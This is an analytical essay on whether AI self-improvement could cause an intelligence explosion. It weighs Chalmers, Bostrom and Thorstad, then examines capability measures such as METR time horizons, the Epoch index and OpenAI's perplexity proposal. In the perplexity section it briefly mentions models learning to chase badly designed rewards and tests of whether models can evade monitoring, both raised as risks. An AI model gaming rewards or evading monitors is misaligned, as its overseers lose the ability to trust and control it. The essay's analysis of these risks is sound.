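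Chalmers needs the thesis to hold only for one kind of system, and only for enough generations to reach superintelligence. If superintelligence means a hundred times human ability, 49 successive gains of 10% are enough. At one generation a year, that would take 49 years, which only just fits "within decades".

The argument for a faster explosion needs a further premise about speed. Chalmers suggests that AI+ would run on hardware much faster than the brain, so later steps would take less time. He and Hutter (2012), in *can intelligence explode*, both treat a speed explosion, in which machines think ever faster, as logically separate from an intelligence explosion, in which they think ever better. If every generation took the same amount of thinking but ran twice as fast as the last, the generation time would halve at each step, as in Solomonoff's example, and even gains of 10% would come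 in quick succession.

Chalmers's evidence for the proportionality thesis is thin. He points out that Alan Turing was only somewhat better at design than an average person, but that Turing could design a computer while the average person could design nothing of importance. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, makes two sound objections. The example comes from the beginning of computing, before anyone had used up the easy discoveries, so it cannot show that large returns would continue. Chalmers also confuses intelligence with design ability. Some of Turing's contemporaries were probably more intelligent than he was and could not have designed a computer.

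Chalmers had expected problems with the proportionality thesis. When he replied in 2012 to 26 commentaries on his article, he was mildly disappointed that none had concentrated on that thesis.

His article also contains a more useful version of the argument, which does without a general measure of intelligence. It needs only some ability, G, that helps a system create others with more of G, and a second ability, H, that people care about for its own sake. Chalmers suggests programming ability for G. If G is the ability to do AI research, and one adds a claim about time, the argument becomes:

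1. People can build a system that is better than they are at AI research.
2. For a stated number of generations, each system can improve on its own research ability by at least the percentage by which it improved on its maker's.
3. The generation time stays short enough for those gains to arrive within a stated period.
4. Large enough gains in research ability also bring gains in H, such as the ability to cure diseases or design weapons.

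Observations could show any of these claims to be false. If AI did most of the research for several generations and the gains kept shrinking, that would be evidence against claim 2. If AI systems became far better at writing AI software but no better at medicine, claim 4 would fail for medicine, and the explosion would matter much less. Chalmers thinks claim 4 is more plausible for science than for wisdom or happiness. The argument can still hold if the link between G and H is weak. If a hundredfold increase in H required a thousandfold increase in G, gains of 10% per generation would take 73 generations instead of 49.

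### What can be observed in Bostrom's formula

Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) describes the process as a rate instead of a chain of machines:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the amount of design effort going into making the system more intelligent, weighted by its quality. Recalcitrance is how much of that effort it takes to raise intelligence by one unit. *Superintelligence 6*, a post written for an online reading group, sets out Bostrom's argument in ten steps and marks the formula, that the rate of growth in intelligence equals optimization power divided by recalcitrance, "true by definition". No observation could refute the formula, because recalcitrance is defined as the effort divided by the progress.

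Measuring the rate of change requires a scale of intelligence. Companies can count part of the optimization power, such as working hours, salaries and computing power, but they can't directly measure its quality, and nobody observes recalcitrance. In the reading-group post's example, public funding for renewable energy rose steeply after the 1979 oil crisis, but the trend in several measures of progress in the technology hardly changed. The formula fits this result whether the money was a poor measure of useful effort or recalcitrance happened to rise just as the money arrived.

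The argument makes predictions only when someone specifies how effort and recalcitrance change as the AI improves. If the AI does all the design work, with effort proportional to its intelligence and constant recalcitrance, its intelligence grows exponentially. In Bostrom's more dramatic example, recalcitrance falls in inverse proportion to intelligence. Suppose the AI begins by contributing as much effort as its human developers, and their effort alone would double its intelligence every 18 months. Its intelligence then doubles in 7.5 months, has grown almost a thousandfold after 17.9 months, and reaches infinity at 18. MIRI's *Davis on AI capability and motivation* points out that Bostrom labelled his equations "intended for illustration only" and did not believe that intelligence could be infinite.

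The assumption that recalcitrance falls still needs a justification. Bostrom's was that computing had improved at about this rate under roughly constant effort. Thorstad points out that the effort was not constant, because each doubling under Moore's Law took eighteen times as much research effort in 2014 as in 1971. He concludes that recalcitrance was rising, and that Bostrom's model would not produce even exponential growth.

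That conclusion doesn't follow from the chip figures alone. The eighteenfold increase is in effort per doubling, but recalcitrance in Bostrom's formula is effort per unit. Transistor counts doubled roughly every two years and rose about three-million-fold over the period, so the effort needed for each additional transistor fell enormously. If intelligence were proportional to transistor counts, and an AI's design effort proportional to its intelligence, the corrected history would give a growth exponent of about 1.8 instead of Bostrom's 2, and the model would still reach infinity.

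If each doubling of transistors instead adds only a fixed amount of intelligence, then the effort per unit of intelligence rose eighteenfold, and the same history is evidence against an explosion. Thorstad believes that intelligence rises much more slowly than transistor counts, and his case against Bostrom depends almost entirely on that belief.

Bostrom also needs the AI to reach "crossover", the point at which its own work drives most of its further improvement. The reading-group post, whose author does not think Bostrom's argument succeeds, calls this the most controversial step and illustrates it with Google. Suppose Google made its search engine 10% faster to use. Its staff might spend 0.5% of their working time searching, so they would save 0.05% of their time, and the next improvement would come 1.0005 times as fast. This feedback is so small that Google would need to improve nearly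 everything its staff did before it sped up progress much.

Some of Bostrom's reasons for expecting low recalcitrance also assume what they need to prove. One is that an AI with two parts might improve suddenly once the slower part passed some threshold. *Critique of Superintelligence Part 2*, from 2018, objects that the jump would be sudden only if the slower part were improving very quickly, which is the question at issue. Bostrom also suggested that a new human-level AI could become much more capable by quickly reading the whole internet. A member of the reading group asked why developers would not already have used that text to get the AI to human level. Developers have since trained language models on huge amounts of internet text while the models were still well below human level.

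### Thorstad's objections

Thorstad argues against a demanding version of the singularity, in which the general intelligence of AI grows at an accelerating rate until it exceeds that of humans by several orders of magnitude. He grants, for the sake of argument, that general intelligence is a coherent idea and that AI may approach the human level, but he disputes the claim about growth. An intelligence that grew by 2% a year would take almost 350 years to increase a thousandfold, and one that doubled every two years would still take 20.

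**Ideas get harder to find.** Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond that is never restocked, where the easy fish are caught first. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of drug research (adjusted for inflation) led to more than forty approved drugs, and by the 2000s it led to less than one. Replacing the researchers with AI does not replenish the supply of easy ideas.

The best reply is that, even if all this is true, an AI explosion would also increase the amount of research being done. Suppose each doubling of AI ability takes 50% more work than the last, but also doubles the amount of research that AI can do. If the first doubling takes twelve months, the second takes nine and the third less than seven. If each doubling instead takes three times as much work as the last, the times are twelve, eighteen and twenty-seven months. Ideas get harder to find in both cases, but progress slows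 down only in the second.

This reply assumes that twice as many AI researchers do about twice as much research. *rebooting the singularity*, a forum post about a paper that Tom Davidson co-wrote in reply to such critics, led to a discussion of this assumption. The post's author argued that copies of one talented researcher could compare well with ordinary hiring, because a company that keeps hiring has to take weaker and weaker candidates. A commenter answered that a company staffed entirely by her copies would have all her blind spots. Both effects are plausible, but the discussion includes no measurement of either. Thorstad's objection shows that an explosion needs high returns to research, but only measurements of r can show that the returns are too low.

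Thorstad expects bottlenecks similar to those in the Amdahl's law model. He thinks some part of AI development will probably be hard to speed up, especially where it involves mining, building factories or generating electricity, and that this part will hold back the rest.

Progress could still become several times faster before it reached such a ceiling, so this objection works much better against unlimited acceleration than against very large acceleration. Its strength also depends on what the AI is trying to improve. Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, simulated agents that search for new capabilities by testing ideas, with each test taking a hundred times as long in the physical version as in the digital one. An agent that always picked the best available idea needed 902 units of time in the physical version and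 9.4 in the digital one. Luuk chose the hundredfold difference, so the simulation can't show how large real delays are, but it does show that perfect judgement about which experiment to run next doesn't shorten the experiment. A fast explosion in materials or medicine is therefore hard to believe. Whether one could happen in software is still an open question, and the answer depends on how much computing power and time its experiments need.

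The transistors in the best chips are only about ten times as wide as a typical atom, they produce a lot of heat, and the factories that make them cost billions of dollars. Thorstad expects every route to better AI to meet limits like these eventually. He also recalls a 1960 model in which the world's population would have become infinite by 2026 if past trends had continued; the population is now a little over 8 billion.

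Both sides can accept that growth will stop. They disagree about whether it will stop before AI is far beyond people. Chalmers replies that it would be surprising if evolution had recently happened to bring humans close to the maximum possible intelligence. Davidson and colleagues' rough estimates also suggest that software on existing chips could improve a great deal. The population example can support either side, since there are still about five times as many people as in 1900. This objection is Thorstad's weakest unless someone can show that a particular limit is close.

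The link from hardware to intelligence is weak. The number of transistors in the best chips rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022. If intelligence were proportional to transistors, computers would have become about 33 million times as intelligent, which Thorstad reasonably finds hard to believe. He cites a survey which found that exponential growth in computing power produced only linear gains in performance in chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil exploration.

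But whether progress is linear depends on the scale. On the Elo scale used in chess, a lead of 400 points means odds of about ten to one. A program that gains 400 points every decade therefore makes linear progress in rating and exponential progress in its odds against a fixed opponent. Chalmers had made the general point that if his argument works on one measure of intelligence, it will almost certainly fail on a rescaled measure, such as a logarithmic one. He therefore restricts it to measures that match people's ordinary sense of how intelligent something is. More computing power can also run more AI researchers at once instead of making each of them more intelligent.

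Thorstad's fourth objection still rules out any argument that infers growth in intelligence directly from chip trends. It leaves open how much more research AI can do with more computing power, because neither chess ratings nor weather forecasts measure that.

### Who has to prove what

Thorstad's case also relies on the general principle that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence. He calls a claim extraordinary if it has a low probability before anyone looks at the particular evidence for it.

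The principle is sound, but the conclusion then depends heavily on the starting probability. Suppose some evidence is ten times as likely if an intelligence explosion is coming as if one is not. A reader who began at 1% should move to about 9%, and one who began at 20% should move to about 71%. They agree about the evidence, so they need to argue about their starting probabilities. Thorstad starts from the view that growth of this kind is unusual. Hanson's history of growth modes would suggest a higher starting probability, at least for the claim that the economy will speed up a lot.

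The starting point also depends on which claim is in dispute. *Rebooting the singularity* separates a strong version of the singularity hypothesis from a weak one, in which growth is less extreme. It considers the weak version easier to defend and nearly as worrying for safety. Evidence that refutes the version Thorstad targets, which involves growth of several orders of magnitude, may not refute the weak version. Defenders shouldn't argue for the weak version and then draw conclusions that need the strong one.

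Thorstad sometimes claims more than his argument supports. He writes that the falsity of the hypothesis "should be uncontroversial", but his objections mostly show that Chalmers and Bostrom have not made their case, so the hypothesis could still be true. His more careful conclusion, that nobody should yet place substantial confidence in the hypothesis, fits his evidence much better.

Chalmers asks opponents to say which obstacle they expect to stop the process, and proponents to show that none will. This is fairer than putting the whole burden on one side, although proponents have a much harder task because they must rule out every obstacle, while opponents need to establish only one.

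### Combining the probabilities

Giving each numbered premise a probability and multiplying the results can easily mislead. Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon's chapter *Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import* (2012) was more cautious. It used verbal estimates, which are hard to multiply, and argued for a "substantial chance" of human-level AI before 2100 and then a "good chance" that vastly superhuman AI would follow.

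If an argument rests on five premises that each have an 80% chance of being true, the chance that all five are true is 33%, provided the premises are independent. Otherwise it could be anywhere from 0%, if each premise fails in different circumstances, to 80%, if all five depend on a single fact, such as whether AI can do research without human help.

The remedy is to estimate the probability of each premise on the assumption that the earlier ones have come true. Chalmers's second and third premises already have this form, since each begins with "if". Someone might give premise 1 a probability of 80%, premise 2 a probability of 90% given AI, and premise 3 a probability of 60% given AI+. The probability that all three hold is then the product, about 43%. The hard part is imagining the later situation properly, which includes accepting that if AI already does research better than people, some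 of today's doubts about AI research have turned out to be wrong.

Success at an earlier step can also make a later step less likely. *Critique of Superintelligence Part 2* argues that any promising AI would already be running on about as much hardware as its developers could get. If people reach AI+ only by using nearly all the available chips, few will be left for a sudden expansion afterwards.

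Splitting a premise into smaller steps can distort the result too. Ten steps at 90% each multiply to about 35%. A member of the *Superintelligence* reading group also suggested that people may judge a task harder after breaking it into parts. A sceptic can therefore make almost any forecast look unlikely by adding steps, unless the probability of each step rises as the steps become smaller.

Multiplying the premises' probabilities, even correctly, gives only the probability of reaching the conclusion by one route. Chalmers notes that people might reach AI+ by enhancing human brains without first building AI, or that a self-improving system might start below human level. The 43% above is therefore the minimum probability of AI++, and rejecting premise 1 would not refute the conclusion.

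Luuk writes premises that can be met in more than one way. He states six conditions for a related claim, that a superintelligent AI could quickly gain catastrophic power. One is that the AI has the knowledge it needs, either from the start or by learning it quickly. If there is a 30% chance that it has the knowledge from the start, and a 50% chance that it learns it quickly otherwise, the condition has a 65% chance of being met. A critic who considered only fast learning would put it at 35%.

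Enthusiasts make the opposite mistake when they treat routes that share a weak point as independent. Three independent routes with a 30% chance each would give a 66% chance that at least one works. But Davidson and colleagues' three feedback loops all need AI that can do research with little human help. If each loop had a 30% chance and all three were certain to succeed or fail together, the chance that at least one works would still be 30%.

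## Choosing a measure of machine intelligence

Chalmers's example of a machine 10% more intelligent than its maker assumes that intelligence has a true zero and equal units, as weight does. Nobody has found such units. *Intelligence Is Not a Quantity*, by Notes from the Circus, recounts that Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter collected about seventy expert definitions of intelligence, and no two quite agreed. Researchers therefore measure narrower things, such as test scores, the length of a task or the cost of running a model. The same few years can look like steady progress, an explosion or a plateau, depending on which measure they choose.

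### Ranking is easier than measuring distance

If one system solves every problem that another solves, and some more besides, it is better at problems of that kind, and any sensible measure will rank it higher. How much higher depends on the measure. Similarly, 20°C is twice 10°C on the Celsius scale, but only 3.5% higher on the Kelvin scale, which starts at absolute zero.

The chess ratings in the previous section rose in a straight line while the odds of winning grew exponentially. That happens because the Elo model gives every player a strength, so that the ratio of two players' strengths is the odds of one beating the other, and the rating is the logarithm of that strength. Suppose a program starts level with an opponent that never improves, and gains 50 rating points a year. (The last two columns count a draw as half a win.)

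| Year | Rating lead | Odds of winning | Share of points won |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 8 | 400 | 10 to 1 | 90.9% |
| 16 | 800 | 100 to 1 | 99.0% |
| 24 | 1,200 | 1,000 to 1 | 99.9% |

The odds grow by about 33% a year, but the share of points won almost stops rising after year 16, so the same record can look like a plateau. Ord finds that some papers overlook the choice of scale and call progress in chess merely linear.

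Ordinary tests behave the same way. If three successive models answer 50%, 75% and 90% of the questions correctly, the gains shrink from 25 points to 15. But the ratio of right to wrong answers goes from 1 to 3 to 9, which is exponential growth.

Even the claim that the growth rate is rising depends on the scale. Suppose a measure of ability stands at 2, 16, 512 and 65,536 in four successive years. It grows eightfold, then 32-fold, then 128-fold, so its growth is super-exponential. An analyst who instead counts the doublings needed to reach each level from 1 records 1, 4, 9 and 16. On that scale, annual growth slows from 300% to 125% to 78%.

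Whether growth reaches a mathematical singularity depends less on the choice of measure. Ord points out that if a quantity reaches infinity on some date, its logarithm reaches infinity on the same date, so analysts using either measure would agree about whether there is a singularity. Unfortunately, this concerns the far end of the curve, which nobody has observed. The growth exponent p also changes with the units. If a model has p = 2 for some measure of ability, it has p = 1.5 for the square of that measure. Both values are above 1 and give a singularity, but neither number means much unless the analyst states the units.

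### The time horizon

METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, measures their ability by the length of the tasks they can complete, based on how long those tasks take people. It times skilled people on tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, lasting from a few seconds to 16 hours. It then gives AI systems the same tasks and fits an S-shaped curve showing how their success rate falls as the tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the fitted success rate is 50%.

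For example, a system might succeed at 80% of one-hour tasks, 50% of four-hour tasks and 20% of sixteen-hour tasks. Its time horizon is four hours at 50% reliability, but one hour at 80%. These hours are how long the tasks take people, and the AI may finish in minutes. A four-hour horizon also doesn't mean that the system can do half of someone's daily work, since much of a job is unlike METR's tasks.

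Hours have a true zero, so a two-hour horizon is twice a one-hour horizon, but whether it represents twice the ability is much less clear. METR estimated a horizon of 293 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 and 719 minutes for its successor, Opus 4.6. In minutes, that increase is larger than the gain from all earlier AI development. An increase of 1.3 doublings is a more believable description of the change in ability. Similarly, a crossword clue that takes an expert ten seconds might take a beginner ten minutes, but hardly anyone would conclude that the expert is 60 times as intelligent.

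The length of a task also depends on who does it. METR found that its own engineers completed some tasks from its codebase about ten times as fast as the outside engineers it hired. Timing faster people would shorten every horizon. The doubling time would stay the same if the speedup were the same for short and long tasks, but familiarity with the code probably saves more time on the long ones.

The horizon has other known faults:

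- **Few long tasks.** The longest tasks take 16 hours, and METR warns against using the current set to estimate horizons beyond that. A text reposted by 53AI quotes METR's finding that the model Claude Mythos Preview could manage "at least" 16 hours, near the upper end of what METR can measure without new tasks. With so few tasks at that end, one more success or failure can move the estimate a lot.
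- **Length mixed with difficulty.** As *Anthropic is going all in on ability without intelligence* complained in 2025, the short tasks tend to be easy ones, such as a web search, while the long ones tend to require specialist knowledge of machine learning. A model that learns more machine learning will therefore get a longer horizon even if it is no better at sustaining long work.
- **Public solutions.** If the solution to a task is on the web, a model may have read it in training. Success then shows memory rather than the ability to do four hours of new work.
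- **Targeting.** Developers decide what to train their models on, and software tasks are attractive because a program can check the answer. Dwarkesh's *The sample efficiency black hole* describes AI companies paying hundreds of specialists per skill to write examples and marking schemes. Horizons will rise faster than general ability if that training concentrates on work resembling METR's tasks.

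### The Epoch Capabilities Index

A single test stops being useful once the best models score close to 100% on it. The research group Epoch AI gets around this by joining many tests into one scale. Its index assumes that each model has one level of ability, C, and that each test has a difficulty, D, and a slope, a, which says how sharply the test separates stronger models from weaker ones. The predicted score is then

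score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

A model whose ability (C) equals a test's difficulty (D) should score 50%. If the slope (a) is 1, a model two units above that level should score 88%, and one three units above, 95%. A computer searches for the values of C, D and a that best fit all the known scores. Two models can be compared without taking the same tests if a third model has taken tests in common with each of them.

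The index's units are arbitrary. When Epoch AI launched the index, it reported that the best models were improving by about 0.6 units a year, roughly the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. It later changed the scale, and on the new one it finds that the top score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. Comparing 14 with 0.6 would suggest a 23-fold acceleration, but nearly all of that is due to the change of units. The zero is arbitrary too, so a score of 150 is not 50% better than a score of 100. A point is easiest to understand as time, and at the recent pace it equals about 26 days of progress by the best models.

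Epoch AI also publishes uncertainty ranges, which show that even ranking models can be hard. OpenAI's o1 scores 142.7, with a 90% range from 140.9 to 143.7. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scores 144.6, with a range from 142.6 to 147.3, so the two ranges overlap. OpenAI's o3 scores 147.1 and is more clearly ahead of o1, because its range starts at 145.3.

The formula also determines the distances between models, because it counts a rise from 50% to 73% on any test as the same gain in ability as a rise from 73% to 88%. Another S-shaped curve could fit the scores about as well and would space the models differently, though it would hardly change their order.

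The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) depends on which tests it includes. Adding many hard coding tests gives coding more weight and raises the scores of models that are unusually good at it. The reference page *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* lists this sensitivity to test selection among the index's weaknesses, along with a shortage of hard tests. Anthropic keeps its own version, built from hundreds of tests, most of them internal. The companion page *Epoch AI* explains that Anthropic's scores are not directly comparable with Epoch's because few tests link the internal data to the public data.

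The best models' scores on Epoch's index have risen linearly since late 2024, while METR's time horizon, measured in hours, has grown exponentially or faster. These results are compatible. If the horizon doubled every six months while the index gained 14 points a year, each doubling would correspond to seven points on the index, and the two graphs would show the same progress on different scales, as ratings and odds do in chess.

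### Infinity as a product of the scale

Some curves go to infinity only because of their units. Suppose an AI system gets 90% of routine tasks right at first and improves by one percentage point a month, so that it reaches 100% after ten months. Over the same period, its average number of tasks per mistake, a version of what engineers call mean time between failures, would rise from 10 to infinity.

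| Month | 0 | 5 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks done correctly | 90% | 95% | 98% | 99% | 100% |
| Tasks per mistake | 10 | 20 | 50 | 100 | infinite |

The first measure rises in a straight line. The second follows a hyperbola, with a mathematical singularity in month 10. The singularity means only that the system stops making mistakes on these tasks in that month. Perfect reliability is rare in practice but not paradoxical.

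Ord borrows terms from physics to distinguish infinities that depend on the choice of measure from those that don't. Karl Schwarzschild's 1916 description of a black hole contained one infinity at the centre and another at the event horizon, the boundary that nothing inside can cross to get out. Physicists took decades to establish that the infinity at the horizon came from the choice of coordinates, while the one at the centre remained in any coordinates. Ord calls the first kind a coordinate singularity and the second an essential singularity. His example uses mean time between failures and percentage reliability. Converting tasks per mistake to a percentage reveals the difference because it fits an unlimited range into a limited one, whereas taking the logarithm would not, because the logarithm also goes to infinity.

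METR's time horizon behaves rather like mean time between failures. Ord argues that even an infinite horizon would mean only that a system was perfectly reliable on the kinds of task tested, however long they were. The system might still be poor at learning from a few examples, learning continually or doing creative work, and another system could solve far harder problems with less computing power. He also doubts that a rise in either measure would make each cycle of self-improvement much shorter, since both measure how long a system can keep working rather than how fast it works.

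A measure can also go to infinity because it is too narrow. If AI solved every problem in one field, a measure of open-ended progress in that field might have no upper limit, while a broader measure hardly moved. So when a model contains a singularity, the first step is to find out what the system could do on that date.

### Capability and efficiency

Capability is what a system can do, and efficiency is how much it does with a given amount of computing power, data or money. Either can change without the other. Suppose better software cuts the computing power needed to run an AI system that does research by a factor of a thousand. Its owner can then run a thousand copies on the same chips, and a graph of research work per chip will rise steeply even though each copy is no more intelligent than before.

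Many models of the software loop measure only efficiency. Davidson and colleagues, for example, have modelled AI that already does research as well as a person. They calculate the amount of AI labour by multiplying computing power by A, the efficiency with which the AI uses that power. This method has the advantage of not requiring a measure of intelligence. But Ord observes that it models an "efficiency explosion", or more precisely a "labour explosion". An intelligence explosion in Good's sense requires better researchers as well as more of them.

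Ord thinks such a model gives something like a lower bound, because the AI could also spend some of its effort on becoming more intelligent. That is a reasonable bound on how much research gets done, but it is much less informative about what the resulting systems could do. Much recent progress has come from training on problems whose answers a computer can check, and Ord notes that performance might level off in fields without such checks, even with unlimited computing power. The returns to software research, r, have the same limitation because they are measured in doublings of efficiency. Finding r above 1 is evidence that the supply of AI labour could accelerate, but a separate argument is needed to show that more labour would lead to greater intelligence.

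"Efficiency" can also refer to learning. François Chollet defines intelligence as the ability to pick up new skills efficiently, so a system that needs fewer examples is more intelligent. Dwarkesh estimates that a person takes in about 200 million tokens (words or pieces of words) by adulthood, while companies train leading models on tens to hundreds of trillions, at least 50,000 times as many. He isn't sure that models have become much better at learning from limited data over the last few years, and attributes most of their progress to more and better data. On Chollet's definition, AI could have become far more capable while its intelligence rose fairly little.

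### The dispute over perplexity

In November 2026 OpenAI proposed measuring machine intelligence without exam questions. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) argued that AI developers should track perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen, with lower values being better. A model that always gave the correct next token a probability of one half would have a perplexity of 2, as if it were choosing between two equally likely options. Companies usually report the logarithm of perplexity, which they also call pretraining loss. The name comes from pretraining, the first stage of training, after which the model is measured and in which it learns from huge amounts of text.

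Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, regards this first stage as the main source of a model's intelligence and later techniques as ways of harnessing it. He published OpenAI's figures, which the company measures on a fixed sample of its own code, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*. The log-perplexity was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* reports that groundbreaking mathematical results began to appear when log-perplexity reached about 0.76. Pachocki suggested that companies agree on limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not cross them until they can monitor their models well enough. A week later, OpenAI's leaders called perplexity "our closest approximation of model IQ" in *People must remain in control of the future*.

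Perplexity doesn't run out of hard questions, and developers can track it across generations of models. But nobody knows how much difference in ability a unit of it represents. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, the fall from 0.99 to 0.76 means that the typical probability a model gave to the correct token rose from about 37% to about 47%. A reader couldn't infer from those percentages the difference between holding a fluent conversation and solving open mathematical problems, and Pachocki accepts that it was not obvious in advance which abilities would appear at which level.

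Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's own curve and called loss an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining. He objected to using it as the basis for a limit. It takes no account of reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models practise tasks and training rewards success. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report on the reply, gives the figures he used for four OpenAI models, with scores from Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch index:

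| Model | Log-perplexity | Index score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

The first three models predict text almost equally well, but their scores differ by up to 22 points. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, attributes much of that gain to reinforcement learning. The fourth row is stronger evidence against OpenAI's proposal, because a limit on perplexity alone would have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, the more capable model. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, quotes Kaplan's conclusion that loss tends to give "a lower bound on model capabilities but not an upper bound".

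Anthropic's index has the faults described above, and its scores differ slightly from the public ones (Epoch gives o3 a score of 147). But the comparison between o3 and GPT-4.5 depends only on their ranking, not on whether the index spaces models correctly. The comparison is strong evidence against using perplexity as the only measure of capability, but weaker evidence against Pachocki, who wanted other measurements as well.

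Kaplan also expects a limit on loss to change how developers behave. They could game the number, or rely more on reinforcement learning, where badly designed rewards can teach a model to chase scores. He would combine a capability index for finished models with tests of whether those models can evade monitoring and a measure of how much AI is speeding up AI research.

Comparisons between companies are harder still, because each measures loss on its own data and splits text into tokens differently. Suppose one method splits a passage into 250 tokens and another splits it into 200, and two models, one using each method, predict the whole passage equally well. If the first model has a log-perplexity of 0.90, the second will have 1.125, because the same total is spread over fewer tokens. Even OpenAI's own curve may have this problem. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz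 (2026) mentions a concern that the company did not correct for a change of method after GPT-4. He also reports Ord's worry that the shape of the curve comes from the way OpenAI measured it. Mowshowitz doubts this but can't rule it out, because the sample of unseen text is small.

Mowshowitz sees little difference on that curve between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. Someone who relied on perplexity alone would have concluded that progress had stalled in those years, though the models improved enormously at reasoning.

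### What a claim about progress should specify

Readers can check a claim about growth in machine intelligence only if it states the measure used, as in "the 50% time horizon on METR's tasks rose tenfold" rather than "AI became ten times better". Stating the measure also keeps readers from applying the result too broadly, since a tenfold longer time horizon on software tasks is no evidence about performance in medicine.

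The analyst should then justify the scale by the question being asked. A chess organiser who wants to predict results can use odds. Someone studying a feedback loop needs to know how much faster research goes with a better system, so the useful unit is research done per month. A model's test score is little help with this unless someone has measured how it relates to research speed. Money also has clear units, and OpenAI's 2023 agreement with Microsoft reportedly tied the arrival of human-level AI to about $100 billion in profits. But Notes from the Circus objects that economic value changes with demand even if the system stays the same.

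The analyst should check the result on a second measure, chosen because it could give a different result. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds a speed-up in 2024 on both its own index and METR's time horizon, but this agreement is only modest evidence, because both measures rely on similar coding and reasoning tests and may share the same distortion. Perplexity and a test of finished models make a better pair, because only the second reflects the effects of reinforcement learning. A result may also hold on only one scale. For example, growth that is exponential in hours is linear in doublings. In such cases the analyst should report both scales and explain which one the argument depends on.

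## Building a growth model and checking what its form assumes

To estimate how far a feedback loop could take AI, an analyst needs a measure of progress so far and an equation linking the current level of AI to the speed of further progress. Nobody knows the true equation, so modellers pick a simple one, and their choice can produce an explosion, or rule one out, before they look at any data. Sandberg's *An overview of models of technological singularity* (2009) compared more than a dozen models from economics, demography and computer science. Its most solid finding was that even slightly increasing returns, where doubling the level more than doubles the speed of progress, tend to produce radical growth. Sandberg valued the models more for making assumptions explicit than for their predictions.

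### Solving the basic equation

To solve dA/dt = kAᵖ, where p is the growth exponent, divide both sides by Aᵖ and integrate, which means adding up the time that each small gain takes. With k = 1 and a starting level of 1, the solutions are:

- **p below 1:** A = (1 + (1 − p)t)^(1/(1 − p)), which grows like a power of time. For p = ½ it is (1 + t/2)².
- **p equal to 1:** A = e^t, which is exponential growth.
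- **p above 1:** A = 1/(1 − (p − 1)t)^(1/(p − 1)). The bottom of the fraction reaches zero at t = 1/(p − 1), so A goes to infinity then.

| p | Level at t = 0.9 | Level at t = 5 | Level at t = 9 | Reaches infinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.9 | 6 | 10 | never |
| 0.5 | 2.1 | 12 | 30 | never |
| 1 | 2.5 | 148 | 8,103 | never |
| 1.1 | 2.6 | 1,024 | 10 billion | at t = 10 |
| 2 | 10 | – | – | at t = 1 |

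At t = 0.9, the rows for p = 1 and p = 1.1 differ by about 4%, but by t = 9 they differ by a factor of more than a million. The roboticist Hans Moravec said he was surprised that just setting the exponent to 2 produced a singularity, though any exponent above 1 does. In *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, Moravec (2003) wrote such exponents as (n + 1)/n and found the singularity at t = n, so it comes later as the exponent approaches 1.

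If A starts out growing at a rate g, it reaches infinity after a time 1/((p − 1)g). *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with p = 1.39 and an initial growth rate that would double A every 4.5 months if it stayed constant. A then reaches infinity in just under 17 months. With p = 1.1 it takes more than five years, and with p = 1.01 it takes 54 years. When p is close to 1, an error of a few hundredths in p can matter more than everything else in the model.

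### Where the exponent comes from

Economists did not invent p for AI. In 1995 Charles Jones proposed an equation for how a society produces ideas, and several recent models of AI research start from it:

dA/dt = δL^λ A^(1−β)

Each symbol stands for something an analyst can argue about:

- **A** is the level of technology. In models of the software loop it is efficiency, the amount of research work that AI does with a given amount of computing power.
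- **L** is the number of researchers.
- **δ** (delta) is the productivity of each researcher.
- **λ** (lambda) describes how well research scales with staff. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers work twice as fast. If λ is ½, they work only 1.4 times as fast, because they duplicate one another's work and have to coordinate.
- **β** (beta) describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 0, a fixed staff improves A by the same percentage every year. If β is 1, it adds only the same amount every year, which is a smaller and smaller percentage.

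If the number of researchers is fixed and β is above 0, growth is slower than exponential. Jones argued that technology had grown exponentially because the population, and with it the supply of researchers, had grown exponentially too.

The same equation gives the returns to software research, r. If research effort L and technology A both grow at steady rates, then A's growth rate, δL^λ/A^β, is constant, which requires L^λ and A^β to grow equally fast. Each doubling of L then produces λ/β doublings of A, so r = λ/β.

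To close the loop, suppose AI does all the research. The number of researchers is then computing power, C, times efficiency, so L = CA. Substituting this into Jones's equation gives

dA/dt = δ(CA)^λ A^(1−β) = δC^λ A^(1+λ−β)

If C stays fixed, this is the basic equation again, with p = 1 + λ − β. Better software adds researchers, which raises the exponent by λ, but it also uses up the easier ideas, which lowers the exponent by β. So p is above 1 exactly when λ is greater than β, that is, when r is above 1.

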